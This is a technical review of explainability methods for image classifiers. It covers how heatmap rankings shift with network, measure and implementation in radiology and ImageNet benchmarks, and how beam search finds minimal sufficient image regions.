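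Tuberculosis accounts for more than half of the total score, although it supplies only 141 of the 3,354 test images. This is because Elangovan and Ting average within each class, which already gives the classes equal influence, and then give rare classes extra weight. The ranking still reverses without the extra weight. InceptionV3 then leads DenseNet201 by 0.768 to 0.736 under LayerCAM and trails by 0.609 to 0.723 under Grad-CAM++. However, the size of the LayerCAM lead does depend on the weighting. It is only 0.019 in the paper's significance tests, whose figures are consistent with a plain average over images. The paper classes this effect as negligible, and its conclusion treats the two networks as about equal under LayerCAM. In the same tests, DenseNet201 leads by 0.127 under Grad-CAM++. The evidence therefore better supports a tie under LayerCAM and a clear difference under Grad-CAM++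 than a full reversal.

The overlaps also vary a lot from image to image, with standard deviations between 0.13 and 0.17. With 2,430 images the averages are still precise, but they are a poor guide to a single patient's heatmap. The tests all give p-values below 0.001, but these apply only to these particular trained networks. Testing more X-rays can't show whether the same three designs would rank in the same order after another training run.

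### Explanations for the InceptionV3 result

Elangovan and Ting suggest that the cause is how the networks are built. In DenseNet201, each layer receives the output of all earlier layers in its block, which may lead the network to refine its features gradually. InceptionV3 processes the image at several scales in parallel, and the two heatmap methods may respond differently to how those pathways interact. ResNet50V2 has shortcuts around its layers that may let it rearrange features more freely. They call these hypotheses, although their introduction lists them as something the paper shows. The three networks differ in many other ways, so testing these ideas would require networks that differ only in how their layers connect.

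One such difference is the resolution of the layers that Elangovan and Ting used. For X-rays of 224 by 224 pixels, these layers have 7 by 7 cells in DenseNet201 and ResNet50V2 but 5 by 5 in InceptionV3. Coarser maps stretched over the same image may overlap more just because they are coarser.

The formulas raise a more serious difficulty. In the standard InceptionV3, the layer in question feeds directly into average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its mean. Every cell of a map therefore affects the class score equally and has the same gradient, $g_k$. LayerCAM multiplies each cell by $\mathrm{ReLU}(g_k)$. Grad-CAM++ multiplies the whole map by $\mathrm{ReLU}(g_k)$ times a factor that is about the same for every feature map if $\alpha$ is close to ½. In that case, the two heatmaps should be nearly identical at both stages, and the two overlaps should match.

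InceptionV3's overlap differs by 0.134 between the methods, and on one COVID-19 X-ray it is 0.949 under LayerCAM and 0.071 under Grad-CAM++. This mismatch means that either this InceptionV3 wasn't the standard version, or the software departed from the usual formulas, for instance by keeping negative gradients. Elangovan and Ting say only that they adapted the output layer, so the cause remains unknown. If the software is the cause, the reversal is a difference between two programs. That would still matter to hospitals, which use such programs, but it would tell us little about parallel pathways.

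The paper also has smaller inconsistencies, such as reporting the effect size of the difference between methods for InceptionV3 as 1.47 in the main text and 0.73 in the appendix. An independent rerun would be more useful than further analysis of the published numbers.

### Whether DenseNet201 is stable in general

Elangovan and Ting recommend DenseNet201 for uses in which explanations matter, because its overlap hardly depended on the method. This consistency holds in every class, with the two methods differing by at most 0.034. But DenseNet201's heatmaps still changed considerably between the two stages under both methods, since an overlap of 0.69 means that almost a third of the marked area was marked at only one stage.

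A single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that one network is more stable whatever the heatmap method, and it is more striking when it comes from two methods as similar as LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++. But that similarity makes them a poor sample for showing that DenseNet201 is stable whatever the method. Both multiply the same feature maps by the same positive gradients, so they are likely to share errors. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients could give quite different results. Elangovan and Ting agree that someone should test methods of those kinds, and under their own rule the recommendation should apply only to the two methods they used.

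The ranking also depends on how one combines the methods. Elangovan and Ting propose scoring a network by its average stability across methods minus the variance between methods. With the overlaps they report as their main result, InceptionV3 scores 0.71 and DenseNet201 scores 0.69. Their published scores rank DenseNet201 first, with 0.736 against 0.675 for InceptionV3, and fit the plain average over images instead.

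Their request that medical device makers name the heatmap method in regulatory submissions depends only on whether the choice of method can change the result.

### Other radiology studies

An earlier study, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), gives some idea of how much a second training run could matter. The researchers trained InceptionV3 twice on the same X-rays, from different random starting points, and used SSIM to compare the two copies' heatmaps. They tested eight heatmap methods on two datasets, one for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and one for pneumonia. They also compared InceptionV3 with DenseNet121.

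| Comparison | Pneumothorax, lowest and highest SSIM | Pneumonia, lowest and highest SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of InceptionV3 | 0.176 (SmoothGrad), 0.643 (XRAI) | 0.270 (SmoothGrad), 0.836 (XRAI) |
| InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 | 0.169 (gradient), 0.487 (XRAI) | 0.184 (SmoothGrad), 0.754 (XRAI) |

For pneumothorax, six of the eight methods, including Grad-CAM, had similarity scores below 0.5 between heatmaps from two separately trained copies of the same design. A difference between one DenseNet201 and one InceptionV3 may therefore reflect chance in training as well as design. Arun and colleagues note that two networks need not have the same explanation, so low similarity isn't necessarily a fault in the heatmaps.

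More repeatable maps aren't necessarily better. XRAI, which builds on Integrated Gradients and scores whole regions, gave the most repeatable maps on both datasets but failed the randomisation test on both. Even when every weight was random, its maps resembled the originals more than maps of two different X-rays usually resemble each other. Some of its repeatability therefore probably comes from the X-ray rather than the network.

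Arun and colleagues also compared the eight heatmap methods with a fixed guess used for every new patient, which was the average of the regions that experts had marked in the training and validation images. Seven of the eight methods, all except XRAI, did not locate the disease significantly better than this fixed guess. Networks trained specifically to locate disease did significantly better than all eight methods.

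Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, also found a result that held across heatmap methods. They compared seven methods, including Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, with radiologists on ten findings such as fluid around the lungs. All seven located the findings significantly worse than the radiologists did, judged against outlines drawn by other radiologists. Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 was generally the best combination, but its overlap with those outlines was still 26.6% worse than the radiologists' on average. The results were similar under two ways of setting the threshold, a check that the stability comparison did not include.

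One exception to the average was consolidation, an area where fluid or other material fills the air spaces, for which Grad-CAM's overlap was 56.1% better than the radiologists'. When Saporta and colleagues instead counted how often the highest-scored point fell inside the outline, Grad-CAM didn't significantly beat the radiologists on any finding. They also point out that either the network or the heatmap method may be responsible when a heatmap highlights the wrong place. The network recognised support devices such as tubes very well, with an AUROC of 0.969, but its heatmaps overlapped with them by only 0.163, so it may have recognised them from other clues.

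Neither study ranks networks by how much their heatmaps change during training, so neither confirms or contradicts the reversal. The same is true of later work. Qiu, Rivaz and Xiao (2023), in *Is visual explanation with Grad-CAM more reliable for deeper neural networks?*, report that Grad-CAM's effectiveness on pneumothorax X-rays varies with the network's architecture. That result applies only to Grad-CAM unless it is repeated with another method. *Development and validation of a deep learning model* (2024), which concerns tuberculosis screening, shows Grad-CAM and XRAI maps for ten X-rays. The two methods mostly marked similar regions but sometimes differed in the extent and severity of what they marked. *MedicalPatchNet* (2026) presents a patch-based network designed to be self-explaining and tests it on the radiologists' outlines that Saporta and colleagues published. That test measures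 whether the highest-scored point falls on the disease, so a network could do well even if the rest of its heatmap changed between training stages.

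## Thirteen heatmap methods on eight image classifiers

If the choice of heatmap method can change which network looks most stable, researchers could try to find the best method and use it for every network. This works only if the same method is best for all of them. In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues tested whether it is by applying thirteen methods to eight networks and comparing the rankings.

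### The networks and the measures

They used 1,000 images from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet in which every object has a pixel-by-pixel outline. Each heatmap explains the class that the network predicted. Before evaluating the heatmaps, they took the absolute values of the scores in each map and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1.

Six of the methods use gradients: the plain gradient, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Gradient SHAP and VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when random noise changes the image. Occlusion, RISE and LIME alter the image, and Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ use the network's internal features. The last two, attention rollout and AttnLRP, need attention weights.

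There are two measures of location. One is the pointing game, scored against a box around the object. The other, the energy score, is the share of the heatmap's total score that falls inside the object's outline $O$:

$$E=\frac{\sum_{i\in O}M_i}{\sum_i M_i}$$

| Network | How it combines parts of the image | Grad-CAM, box | Grad-CAM, outline | Grad-CAM++, box | VarGrad, box | VarGrad, outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
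| ResNet-50 | Convolution | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | Attention between all patches | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | Attention within windows | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | Attention to a coarser copy of the features | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | Attention within blocks and across a sparse grid | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
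| MobileViT-v2 | Convolution mixed with attention | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | Linear attention, a cheaper form | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | Linear attention | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Random map | | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

Grad-CAM and VarGrad tie for first place in the pointing game on ResNet-50, but Grad-CAM comes last on EfficientViT-B2, where it does worse than a random point. Grad-CAM++ does almost as well as Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 but worse than a random point on ViT-B/16. The plain gradient scores 0.82 on ResNet-50 and between 0.58 and 0.65 on four of the transformers, but 0.90 on MobileViT-v2.

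Nishankar and colleagues blame linear attention for Grad-CAM's failure on the EfficientViT networks. On 20 images, the strength of the final features varied much less from place to place in EfficientViT than in Swin-B, which left Grad-CAM less variation to build a heatmap from. This is plausible, but both networks with linear attention belong to the same family and differ from the others in more than their attention. The eight networks also range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, and Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of design and size.

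### Boxes and outlines

Grad-CAM scores a perfect 1.00 in the pointing game on three networks, but on the same three it puts only 51% to 60% of its total score on the object. Most of this gap arises because the pointing game accepts a peak anywhere in the object's box, while the second measure counts only the score inside the object's outline. On average, the box covers 59% of the image and the outline covers 18%. With these proportions, a map that spread its score evenly over the box would always pass the pointing game but would put only 0.18/0.59, or about 31%, of its score on the object.

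Grad-CAM maps tend to be compact and central, which is enough to hit a large central box. They are also coarse. In several of these networks, the final features form a 7 by 7 grid in which each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of the image, so the map can't follow the edge of an object. The pointing game doesn't measure this because it uses only the location of the map's peak.

Under the energy score, VarGrad beats Grad-CAM on three networks, ties on two and loses on three. Nishankar and colleagues report that no method scores above 0.60, but they computed this score for only six of the thirteen methods. They left out rollout, AttnLRP and all the perturbation methods.

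The energy score is a better measure of location, but it still doesn't measure faithfulness, because a network may use what lies outside the outline.

### How far the rankings carry over

Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by their pointing game results on each network, then computed the rank correlation for every pair of networks. The average correlation was 0.35, and the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was 0.17. They base their claim that CNN rankings don't reliably carry over to transformers mainly on these figures.

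Only one of the eight networks, ResNet-50, is a pure CNN. MobileViT-v2 also uses convolution, but mixes it with attention. The average of 0.35 covers 28 pairs of networks, and ResNet-50 is in only seven of them, so most of the average compares transformers with one another. The published pointing-game scores allow a separate calculation for ResNet-50:

| Network | Rank correlation with ResNet-50 |
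|---|---|
| PVT-v2 | 0.82 |
| Swin-B | 0.73 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.64 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.62 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.48 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.17 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | −0.15 |

The main divide is between the two EfficientViT networks and the other six. The EfficientViT networks correlate at 0.67 with each other, but at about zero, on average, with the rest. ResNet-50's average correlation with the seven other networks is 0.48, while those seven average 0.31 with one another. Without the EfficientViT networks, these figures rise to 0.66 and 0.61. A ranking made on ResNet-50 would have been a better guide to Swin-B than one made on ViT-B/16.

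So the benchmark shows that a ranking can fail on a new network, but not that the difference between CNNs and transformers is the reason. Testing that explanation would require including several CNNs to see how much their rankings differ from one another.

Some of the disagreement may also be chance. Nishankar and colleagues report using all 1,000 images throughout, but 53 of the 55 pointing-game scores for the five networks from PVT-v2 to EfficientViT-B2 are multiples of 0.02. This pattern would be very unlikely with 1,000 images but expected with 50. With 50 images, a score of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.04, so many neighbouring ranks could swap by chance. Grad-CAM's fall from 0.98 to 0.55 is too large to explain this way.

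### Stable maps and attention rollout

The benchmark measures stability by slightly altering each image three times and recording the largest change in the heatmap. Lower values are better. Attention rollout on ViT-B/16 has the lowest value of any method on any network, 0.09, but its pointing-game score on that network is 0.64, hardly better than picking a point at random.

Its formula helps to explain both results. ViT-B/16 cuts the image into patches and adds a class token, an extra element that collects information from the patches and from which the network reads its prediction. In each layer $l$, a matrix $A_l$ records how much each element attends to every other. Rollout averages this matrix with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the information each element keeps, and multiplies the results over all layers:

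$$R_l=\tfrac12(A_l+I)R_{l-1},\qquad R_0=I$$

The heatmap is the class token's row of the final matrix. Suppose there are only two patches, and each always attends equally to both. After one layer, each patch is 75% itself and 25% the other. After two layers, the split is 62.5% to 37.5%, and the gap halves again with each further layer. After eleven layers, the two patches are almost identical mixtures. Even if the class token then attends to only one of them, rollout gives both nearly the same score. Real attention is less even, but repeated averaging still pushes the map toward uniform scores.

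A nearly flat map changes little when the image changes. Rollout also doesn't use a class score, so it produces the same map for "husky" and "shih-tzu".

AttnLRP starts from the class score, like other forms of LRP. At each attention step, it splits the relevance equally between the attention weights and the content they combine, then passes it back towards the image. It scores 0.83 in the pointing game on ViT-B/16, but its stability value is 0.93, about ten times worse than rollout's. Nishankar and colleagues ran both methods on ViT-B/16 only. None of the other networks has a class token, which rollout needs, and AttnLRP has no published rules for their kinds of attention, so neither method can be used on all eight classifiers.

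Grad-CAM++ has the opposite problem. Its average stability value is 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 17.2 on ViT-B/16. A few extreme images account for much of the difference. In a rerun on 100 images, the median on ViT-B/16 was 2.0, while the worst image had a value of 523. Nishankar and colleagues explain that Grad-CAM++ divides by a sum of higher derivatives, which can come close to zero when every patch attends to every other.

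Another possible cause lies in the simplified formula that Lerma and Lucas found in most software. Its denominator is 2 plus the gradient times the sum of the activations. In ResNet-50, activations after ReLU are never negative, so the denominator is at least 2 wherever the gradient is positive. Transformer activations can be negative, so the denominator can reach zero even without higher derivatives. The benchmark doesn't test either explanation.

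### Faithfulness scores close to zero

Faithfulness should matter most when choosing the best method, but the benchmark hardly separates the methods on this criterion. Its main measure, Faithfulness Correlation, replaces 224 random pixels, sums their heatmap scores and records the change in the output. After 20 such trials on one image, it correlates the sums with the changes. Averaged over images, the correlations for every method and network lie between −0.072 and 0.085. A test found no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57).

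These settings leave little chance of finding one. The 224 pixels are less than half a percent of the image, so replacing them may barely affect the network. For 20 pairs of unrelated numbers, a correlation has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{19}$, or about 0.23. The results for single images vary by about the same amount, so they look much like such correlations. A related measure, Faithfulness Estimate, varies more but changes sign between networks. For example, Grad-CAM scores 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on MaxViT-S.

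A different method comes first on each of the other measures. SmoothGrad has the best average rank in the pointing game, and RISE is the most stable of the eleven methods that run on every network. LIME gives the most concentrated maps, partly because it uses whole segments instead of pixels. Computing time rules out some choices in practice, since occlusion takes 11 seconds per image and Grad-CAM takes about 0.03 seconds.

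### One name for many computations

Even if one method were the clear winner, its name might refer to more than one procedure. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, audited 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a closely related method to transformers. Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of a convolutional layer by their gradients, but a transformer has no such layer, so researchers must decide what to use instead.

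| Choice | Some of the options |
|---|---|
| What replaces the feature maps | Patch features before attention, the attention weights, or features after a later step |
| Layer | Any layer of the network |
| Which gradients set the weights | Those of the class token, or the average over all patches |
| What the gradient is taken of | The class score, a probability, or how well an image matches a caption |
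| How to combine attention heads, which compute attention in parallel | Before or after setting negative values to zero |

These choices can change the map considerably. If two attention heads contribute 3 and −2 to a patch's score, adding them before applying ReLU gives 1, while applying ReLU to each before adding gives 3. The choice of layer also matters when gradients weight the map. A standard transformer passes only the class token from its last layer to the classifier, so the patch features after that layer don't affect the prediction. Their gradients are zero, and a map weighted by them is blank.

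Wall and colleagues count well over 100 plausible versions of Grad-CAM for a single ViT-B/16 and a photograph of a terrier. Some of the resulting maps highlight the dog, others highlight its surroundings, and some look almost like negatives of the maps that highlight the dog. Maps from middle layers were often more convincing than those from the last layer. If a researcher picks the most convincing map without reporting the choice, readers can't reproduce it.

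Of the 175 papers, 101 cite only methods designed for CNNs. Another 17 cite only a software library, and 13 cite nothing. Just 26 justify their version or clearly adopt one from earlier work, and these 26 use 13 different versions. The other 18 cite suitable earlier work without saying whether they followed it. The papers come from a few computer vision and machine learning venues and one open-access journal, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. Citations also don't show what the researchers computed, though some may have published their code.

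In the thirteen-method benchmark's main results, Grad-CAM's stability value on ViT-B/16 is 1.94. In the 100-image rerun, for which Nishankar and colleagues wrote their own short program, the average is 0.27. They attribute the difference to the software and the choice of layer. The difference is larger than the one between Grad-CAM and several other methods on that network, so Grad-CAM's ranking there applies to only one version of the method.

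### Rankings that change with the measure

The ranking of methods also depends on how researchers measure quality. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) compares 17 methods on 20 measures in a benchmark called LATEC. Eleven of the measures are meant to capture faithfulness. For images, the benchmark uses three datasets and three networks. The table ranks four of the methods on six of the faithfulness measures, from 1 (best) to 17 (worst).

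| Measure | Occlusion | Attention rollout | Gradient × Input | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 2 | 17 | 3 | 14 |
| Region Perturbation | 3 | 5 | 7 | 16 |
| Pixel Flipping | 16 | 3 | 7 | 17 |
| Insertion | 12 | 3 | 8 | 17 |
| Deletion | 15 | 7 | 5 | 17 |
| ROAD | 8 | 2 | 15 | 10 |

Someone who tested only with Faithfulness Correlation would recommend occlusion and reject rollout. With Pixel Flipping, the same person would do the opposite.

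Klein and colleagues trace much of this to similarities between a measure and a method. Region Perturbation replaces whole regions of the image, as occlusion does. Pixel Flipping, insertion and deletion change the image in much smaller steps, and occlusion can't rank the pixels within a region. Han and colleagues found the same kind of advantage on tabular data.

Pixel Flipping, insertion and deletion are also near-duplicates and tend to rank methods similarly. ROAD, which fills removed pixels with noisy values estimated from their surroundings so that the image looks less artificial, tends to rank methods in the opposite order. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend using many varied measures and reporting how much they disagree. Reporting the disagreement exposes the problem, but an average rank still depends on which measures are included.

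LIME's consistently low ranks may reflect the small number of samples it was given more than the method itself. Klein and colleagues divided each image into nearly 200 patches but fitted each LIME explanation to only ten altered copies, which is too few to determine a weight for every patch.

LATEC gives more reason than the thirteen-method benchmark to expect rankings to carry over between networks. Its image networks are two CNNs (ResNet50 and EfficientNet) and one transformer. For the 14 methods that run on all three, the average faithfulness rankings for the CNNs and the transformer have a rank correlation of about 0.72. Rankings were generally more similar between the two CNNs than between the CNNs and the transformer, so the type of network seems to matter somewhat. LRP and the Grad-CAM family were the main exceptions to the agreement between the CNNs and the transformer. On images,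 Grad-CAM++ ranked 4th of 14 for the CNNs but 14th of 17 for the transformer.

Klein and colleagues suggest trying Expected Gradients, another name for Gradient SHAP, first because it was among the best methods for both faithfulness and stability. On images, it ranked first on three of their six stability measures but seventh on the one that Nishankar and colleagues used. In the thirteen-method benchmark, only Gradient SHAP and LIME were significantly less stable than RISE.

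## Beam search for the smallest sufficient regions of an image

Rankings of heatmap methods change with the network and the measure of quality, so picking the top-ranked method doesn't establish what a network relies on. Searching directly for patches that preserve the prediction avoids part of this problem. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2021) developed such a search in *Structured Attention Graphs for Understanding Deep Image Classifications*, which appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS as *One Explanation is Not Enough*.

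### The definition

Let $x$ be the image and $c$ the class the network assigns to it. Let $f_c(N)$ be the network's confidence in $c$ when it sees only the patches in the set $N$ and a baseline fills the rest. The set $N$ is a minimal sufficient explanation (MSE) if

$$f_c(N)\ge P_h\,f_c(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{n\subset N} f_c(n)<P_h\,f_c(x)$$

where $n$ runs over the proper subsets of $N$. Shitole and colleagues set $P_h$ to 0.9. If the network's confidence in "pomeranian" is 0.8 for the whole photograph, an MSE must reach 0.72, and every smaller set within it must fall short of that. Minimal doesn't mean smallest. An image can have one MSE of three patches and another of eight, as long as neither contains the other.

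For the OR function at (1,1), with a baseline of zeros, either input alone gives the full output of 1, so OR has two MSEs of one input each. For AND, one input alone gives 0, so the only MSE contains both inputs. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values gave 0.5 to every input in both cases, so MSEs distinguish two functions that those methods could not.

MSEs alone don't distinguish the plain average $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)$ from AND. For the average, one input alone gives 0.5, which is below 0.9, so the only MSE again contains both inputs. To tell the two functions apart, one also needs the output for a single input, which is 0.5 for the average and 0 for AND.

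Finding every MSE of a real image is out of the question. Shitole and colleagues divide the image into a grid of 7 by 7 patches, which already allows $2^{49}$ combinations, or about 560 trillion. The number of MSEs could be enormous too. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, point out that no minimal explanation can contain another, so by a theorem of Sperner's an image with $n$ parts has at most

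$$\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2\rfloor}$$

of them. For 49 patches the limit is about 63 trillion. A classifier that merely checks whether about half of the image is green would reach it on an all-green image. Real networks have far fewer, but any practical search has to skip nearly all the combinations.

### The steps of the search

Beam search builds combinations one patch at a time and keeps only a fixed number $w$, the beam width, after each round.

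1. Average an ordinary heatmap over each of the 49 patches, and rank the patches by the result.
2. Start with the $w$ highest-ranked patches, each as a combination of one.
3. Extend each combination by one patch, trying up to 15 of the patches that the heatmap ranks highest.
4. Run the network on every extended combination and keep the $w$ with the highest confidence.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the combinations in the beam meet the definition of an MSE.

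Each round takes at most $15w$ runs of the network, which is 45 for a width of 3 and 225 for a width of 15.

The heatmap determines where the search starts and which patches it can add. For example, the search can extend a nine-patch combination only with one of the heatmap's 24 top-ranked patches, so all the patches in a ten-patch MSE come from the top half of the ranking. Chockler and colleagues say the search space is reduced at random, which doesn't fit the procedure in the original paper. They also note that the program needs access to the network's gradients. The search itself uses only the network's output, so the gradients are presumably for the heatmap, which Shitole and colleagues describe as a perturbation map.

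They also tried an exhaustive alternative, which tests every combination of the highest-ranked patches up to a fixed size. An early version tested combinations of up to three of the top 20 patches, including 1,140 combinations of exactly three. This finds every MSE within those limits, but it can't find an MSE of four patches.

### A worked search

Suppose an image has four patches that matter, and the network's confidence in the whole image is 1, so an MSE must reach a confidence of 0.90. The heatmap ranks the patches A, B, C, D, and the beam width is 2.

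| One patch | Confidence | Two or three patches | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | AB | 0.70 |
| B | 0.40 | AC | 0.92 |
| C | 0.35 | AD | 0.55 |
| D | 0.10 | BC | 0.60 |
| | | BD | 0.45 |
| | | CD | 0.95 |
| | | ABD | 0.93 |

The search starts with A and B. Extending them gives AB, AC, AD, BC and BD. AC (0.92) and AB (0.70) have the highest confidence, so they stay in the beam. AC passes the threshold but neither A nor C does alone, so AC is an MSE and needs no further patches.

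In the next round, only AB needs extending. ABC can't be minimal because it contains AC. ABD reaches 0.93, and none of the smaller sets within it reaches 0.90, so it is also an MSE. Both places in the beam now hold an MSE, so the search ends.

The search missed CD, which has only two patches and the highest confidence in the table. It starts from A and from B and never drops a patch, so every combination it builds contains A or B. With a beam width of 3, it would also have started from C and found CD. But on a real grid of 49 patches, even a width of 15 leaves 34 that are not starting points.

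The same weakness shows up in a related task, describing what a single neuron responds to by combining concepts with AND, OR and NOT. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) compares beam search with an algorithm guaranteed to find the best description. For some neurons, beam search found a worse one, and one reason the paper gives is that beam search "cannot backtrack on earlier decisions". These descriptions are not MSEs, so the error rates don't carry over, but the cause is the same as in the example.

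A search can also mistakenly accept a combination that is too large. If the search had reached BCD before trying CD, BCD might have looked like an MSE. Ruling this out for a combination of ten patches means testing all 1,022 smaller, non-empty combinations. If extra patches never lower the confidence, ten tests are enough, each with one patch removed. Shitole and colleagues assume that this holds with few exceptions. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) shows some exceptions, in which a few patches give a network more confidence than the whole photograph.

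### How much of the image is enough

Shitole and colleagues ran the search on VGGNet, a CNN, with images from the ImageNet validation set. The NeurIPS paper reports using 50,000 images, while *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, the group's later summary, reports 5,000. For about 80% of the images, the search found an MSE containing at most ten of the 49 patches, about a fifth of the image.

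With the same number of patches, Grad-CAM and I-GOS explained only about 50% of the images. I-GOS is an earlier heatmap method from the Oregon State group that looks for a small mask whose removal lowers the network's confidence as much as possible.

The 80% figure is good evidence that this network can usually classify a photograph confidently from a small part of it. The gap between 80% and 50% is much weaker evidence against the heatmaps, because the search directly optimises the criterion used in the comparison, while neither Grad-CAM nor I-GOS is designed to find the fewest sufficient patches. In the OR function, I-GOS would have to remove both inputs to lower the output, although either one alone is sufficient. A fairer comparison would have been with iGOS++, the group's later method, which also optimises for high confidence when only the marked region is visible.

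The size of an MSE also depends on the baseline. The main experiments replaced hidden patches with zeros. When Shitole and colleagues used a heavily blurred copy of the image, patch combinations of a given size explained more of the images. They suggest that black patches create artificial edges that confuse the classifier. That is plausible, but evidence that survives the blurring would also make a small set of patches look sufficient when it isn't. In a later summary, the group recommends checking that the network's confidence in the fully blurred image is close to zero.

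### How many explanations one image has

The number of MSEs depends on how much overlap is allowed. In the worked example, AC and ABD share patch A, so they count as one explanation if MSEs can't overlap and as two if they can share one patch. Shitole and colleagues counted both ways. Their ResNet model was ResNet-50.

| Network and beam width | No overlap: mean | Variance | Most common count | One shared patch: mean | Variance | Most common count |
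|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet, 3 | 1.72 | 0.98 | 1 | 4.18 | 7.24 | 2 |
| VGGNet, 15 | 1.87 | 1.01 | 2 | 4.51 | 7.22 | 3 |
| ResNet, 3 | 1.66 | 2.61 | 1 | 3.27 | 5.49 | 1 |
| ResNet, 15 | 1.73 | 2.62 | 1 | 3.41 | 5.94 | 1 |

The paper's conclusion rounds the VGGNet means to two explanations per image without overlap and five with an overlap of one patch. The mean with overlap is above 4 even though the beam holds only three combinations, which suggests that the program also records MSEs that don't stay in the beam.

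The paper also reports how many images have only a single MSE.

| Overlap allowed | Images with only one MSE | Images left over |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 21% |
| One patch | 59% | 41% |

These two sets of results are hard to reconcile. If 79% of the images have one MSE, the most common count must be 1, but the reported mode for VGGNet with a beam width of 15 is 2. To reach the reported mean of 1.87, the other 21% of images would need an average of about 5.1 non-overlapping MSEs. The variance would then be at least 2.8, but the published variance is 1.01. If MSEs may share one patch, the remaining 41% of images would need an average of 9.6, and the variance would be at least 17.7 instead of 7.22. The results for a beam width of 3 conflict in the same way. The two sets of counts may therefore come from different images or use different rules for which MSEs are distinct.

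According to the group's later summary, about 30% of images have more than one explanation when MSEs may share one patch. This is lower than the remaining 41% in the second table, and it is even harder to reconcile with the high averages in the first.

Chockler and colleagues ran the published program on ResNet50, with default settings and no overlap, and compared it with their own tool, MultEX. Both tools had to reach 90% of the original confidence. The percentages below are shares of 3,923 ImageNet photographs.

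| Explanations found | Beam search | MultEX |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,757 (70%) | 2,052 (52%) |
| 2 | 733 (19%) | 1,216 (31%) |
| 3 | 246 (6%) | 489 (12%) |
| 4 or more | 187 (5%) | 166 (4%) |

The beam search column averages about 1.5 explanations per image, a little below Shitole and colleagues' mean for ResNet, and the most common count is 1 in both. On two other collections of photographs, PASCAL VOC and ECSSD, the search found a single explanation for 79% and 73% of the images. A second group's results therefore support the claims that the search can find just one non-overlapping MSE in most images and more than one in a sizeable minority.

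MultEX found a second explanation for 48% of the ImageNet photographs, compared with 30% for beam search. MultEX first hides random parts of the image many times to estimate how much each pixel contributes to the classification. It then reveals the image through small, randomly placed circles, and enlarges or moves each circle until the visible part is sufficient. Finally, it removes unnecessary pixels. Because it can start anywhere, it can more easily find an explanation such as CD. Its regions also don't have to follow a grid, so they can be smaller and more of them can fit into one image without overlapping. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages, but it suggests treating the beam search count as a minimum.

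Widening the beam helps little. Increasing the width from 3 to 15 raised VGGNet's mean without overlap only from 1.72 to 1.87, while the average time to search one image rose from 11 to 28 seconds. In the same test, Grad-CAM took 3 seconds and I-GOS took 5.

The number of MSEs found per image can be much higher without a strict limit on overlap. Using a beam width of 5 and a blurred baseline, Jiang and colleagues found an average of 6.93 MSEs per image for VGG19, with an average size of 7.17 patches. Many of these presumably share patches, so an image's "seven explanations" could be either variations on one region or separate pieces of evidence.

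### Objections to the threshold and the grid

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, object that an MSE doesn't have to preserve the classification. Suppose the network's confidence in "husky" is 0.40 for the whole photograph. A set of patches that gives "husky" 0.37 passes the test even if it gives "shih-tzu" 0.50.

At the usual threshold of 0.9, this can happen only when the network is unsure about the whole image. If its confidence in the top class is above 0.56, an MSE keeps that class above 0.50, and no other class can be higher. In the rerun on ResNet50, the explained class stayed on top for 94% of the ImageNet photographs, 84% from PASCAL VOC and 86% from ECSSD. When Chockler and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0.9 to 0.01, the figure for ImageNet fell to 2%. The objection is therefore decisive against a very low threshold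 but minor at 0.9. Researchers can also remove the problem by discarding any set that changes the top class.

Kelly and colleagues prefer to look for a minimal set of pixels that keeps the top class, whatever the confidence. They acknowledge that this rule has the opposite weakness, since the network's confidence in the sets can be very low. In an example from Chockler and colleagues, ResNet50 classifies a photograph of a tennis player as "tennis racket". Three separate regions preserve that class, each with a confidence of about 0.25 or less. One of them shows part of the player's shorts and no racket. The network may have learned to associate tennis clothing with rackets, or "tennis racket" may just be the class that happens to rank first when the evidence is poor. A threshold on confidence helps to distinguish these cases.

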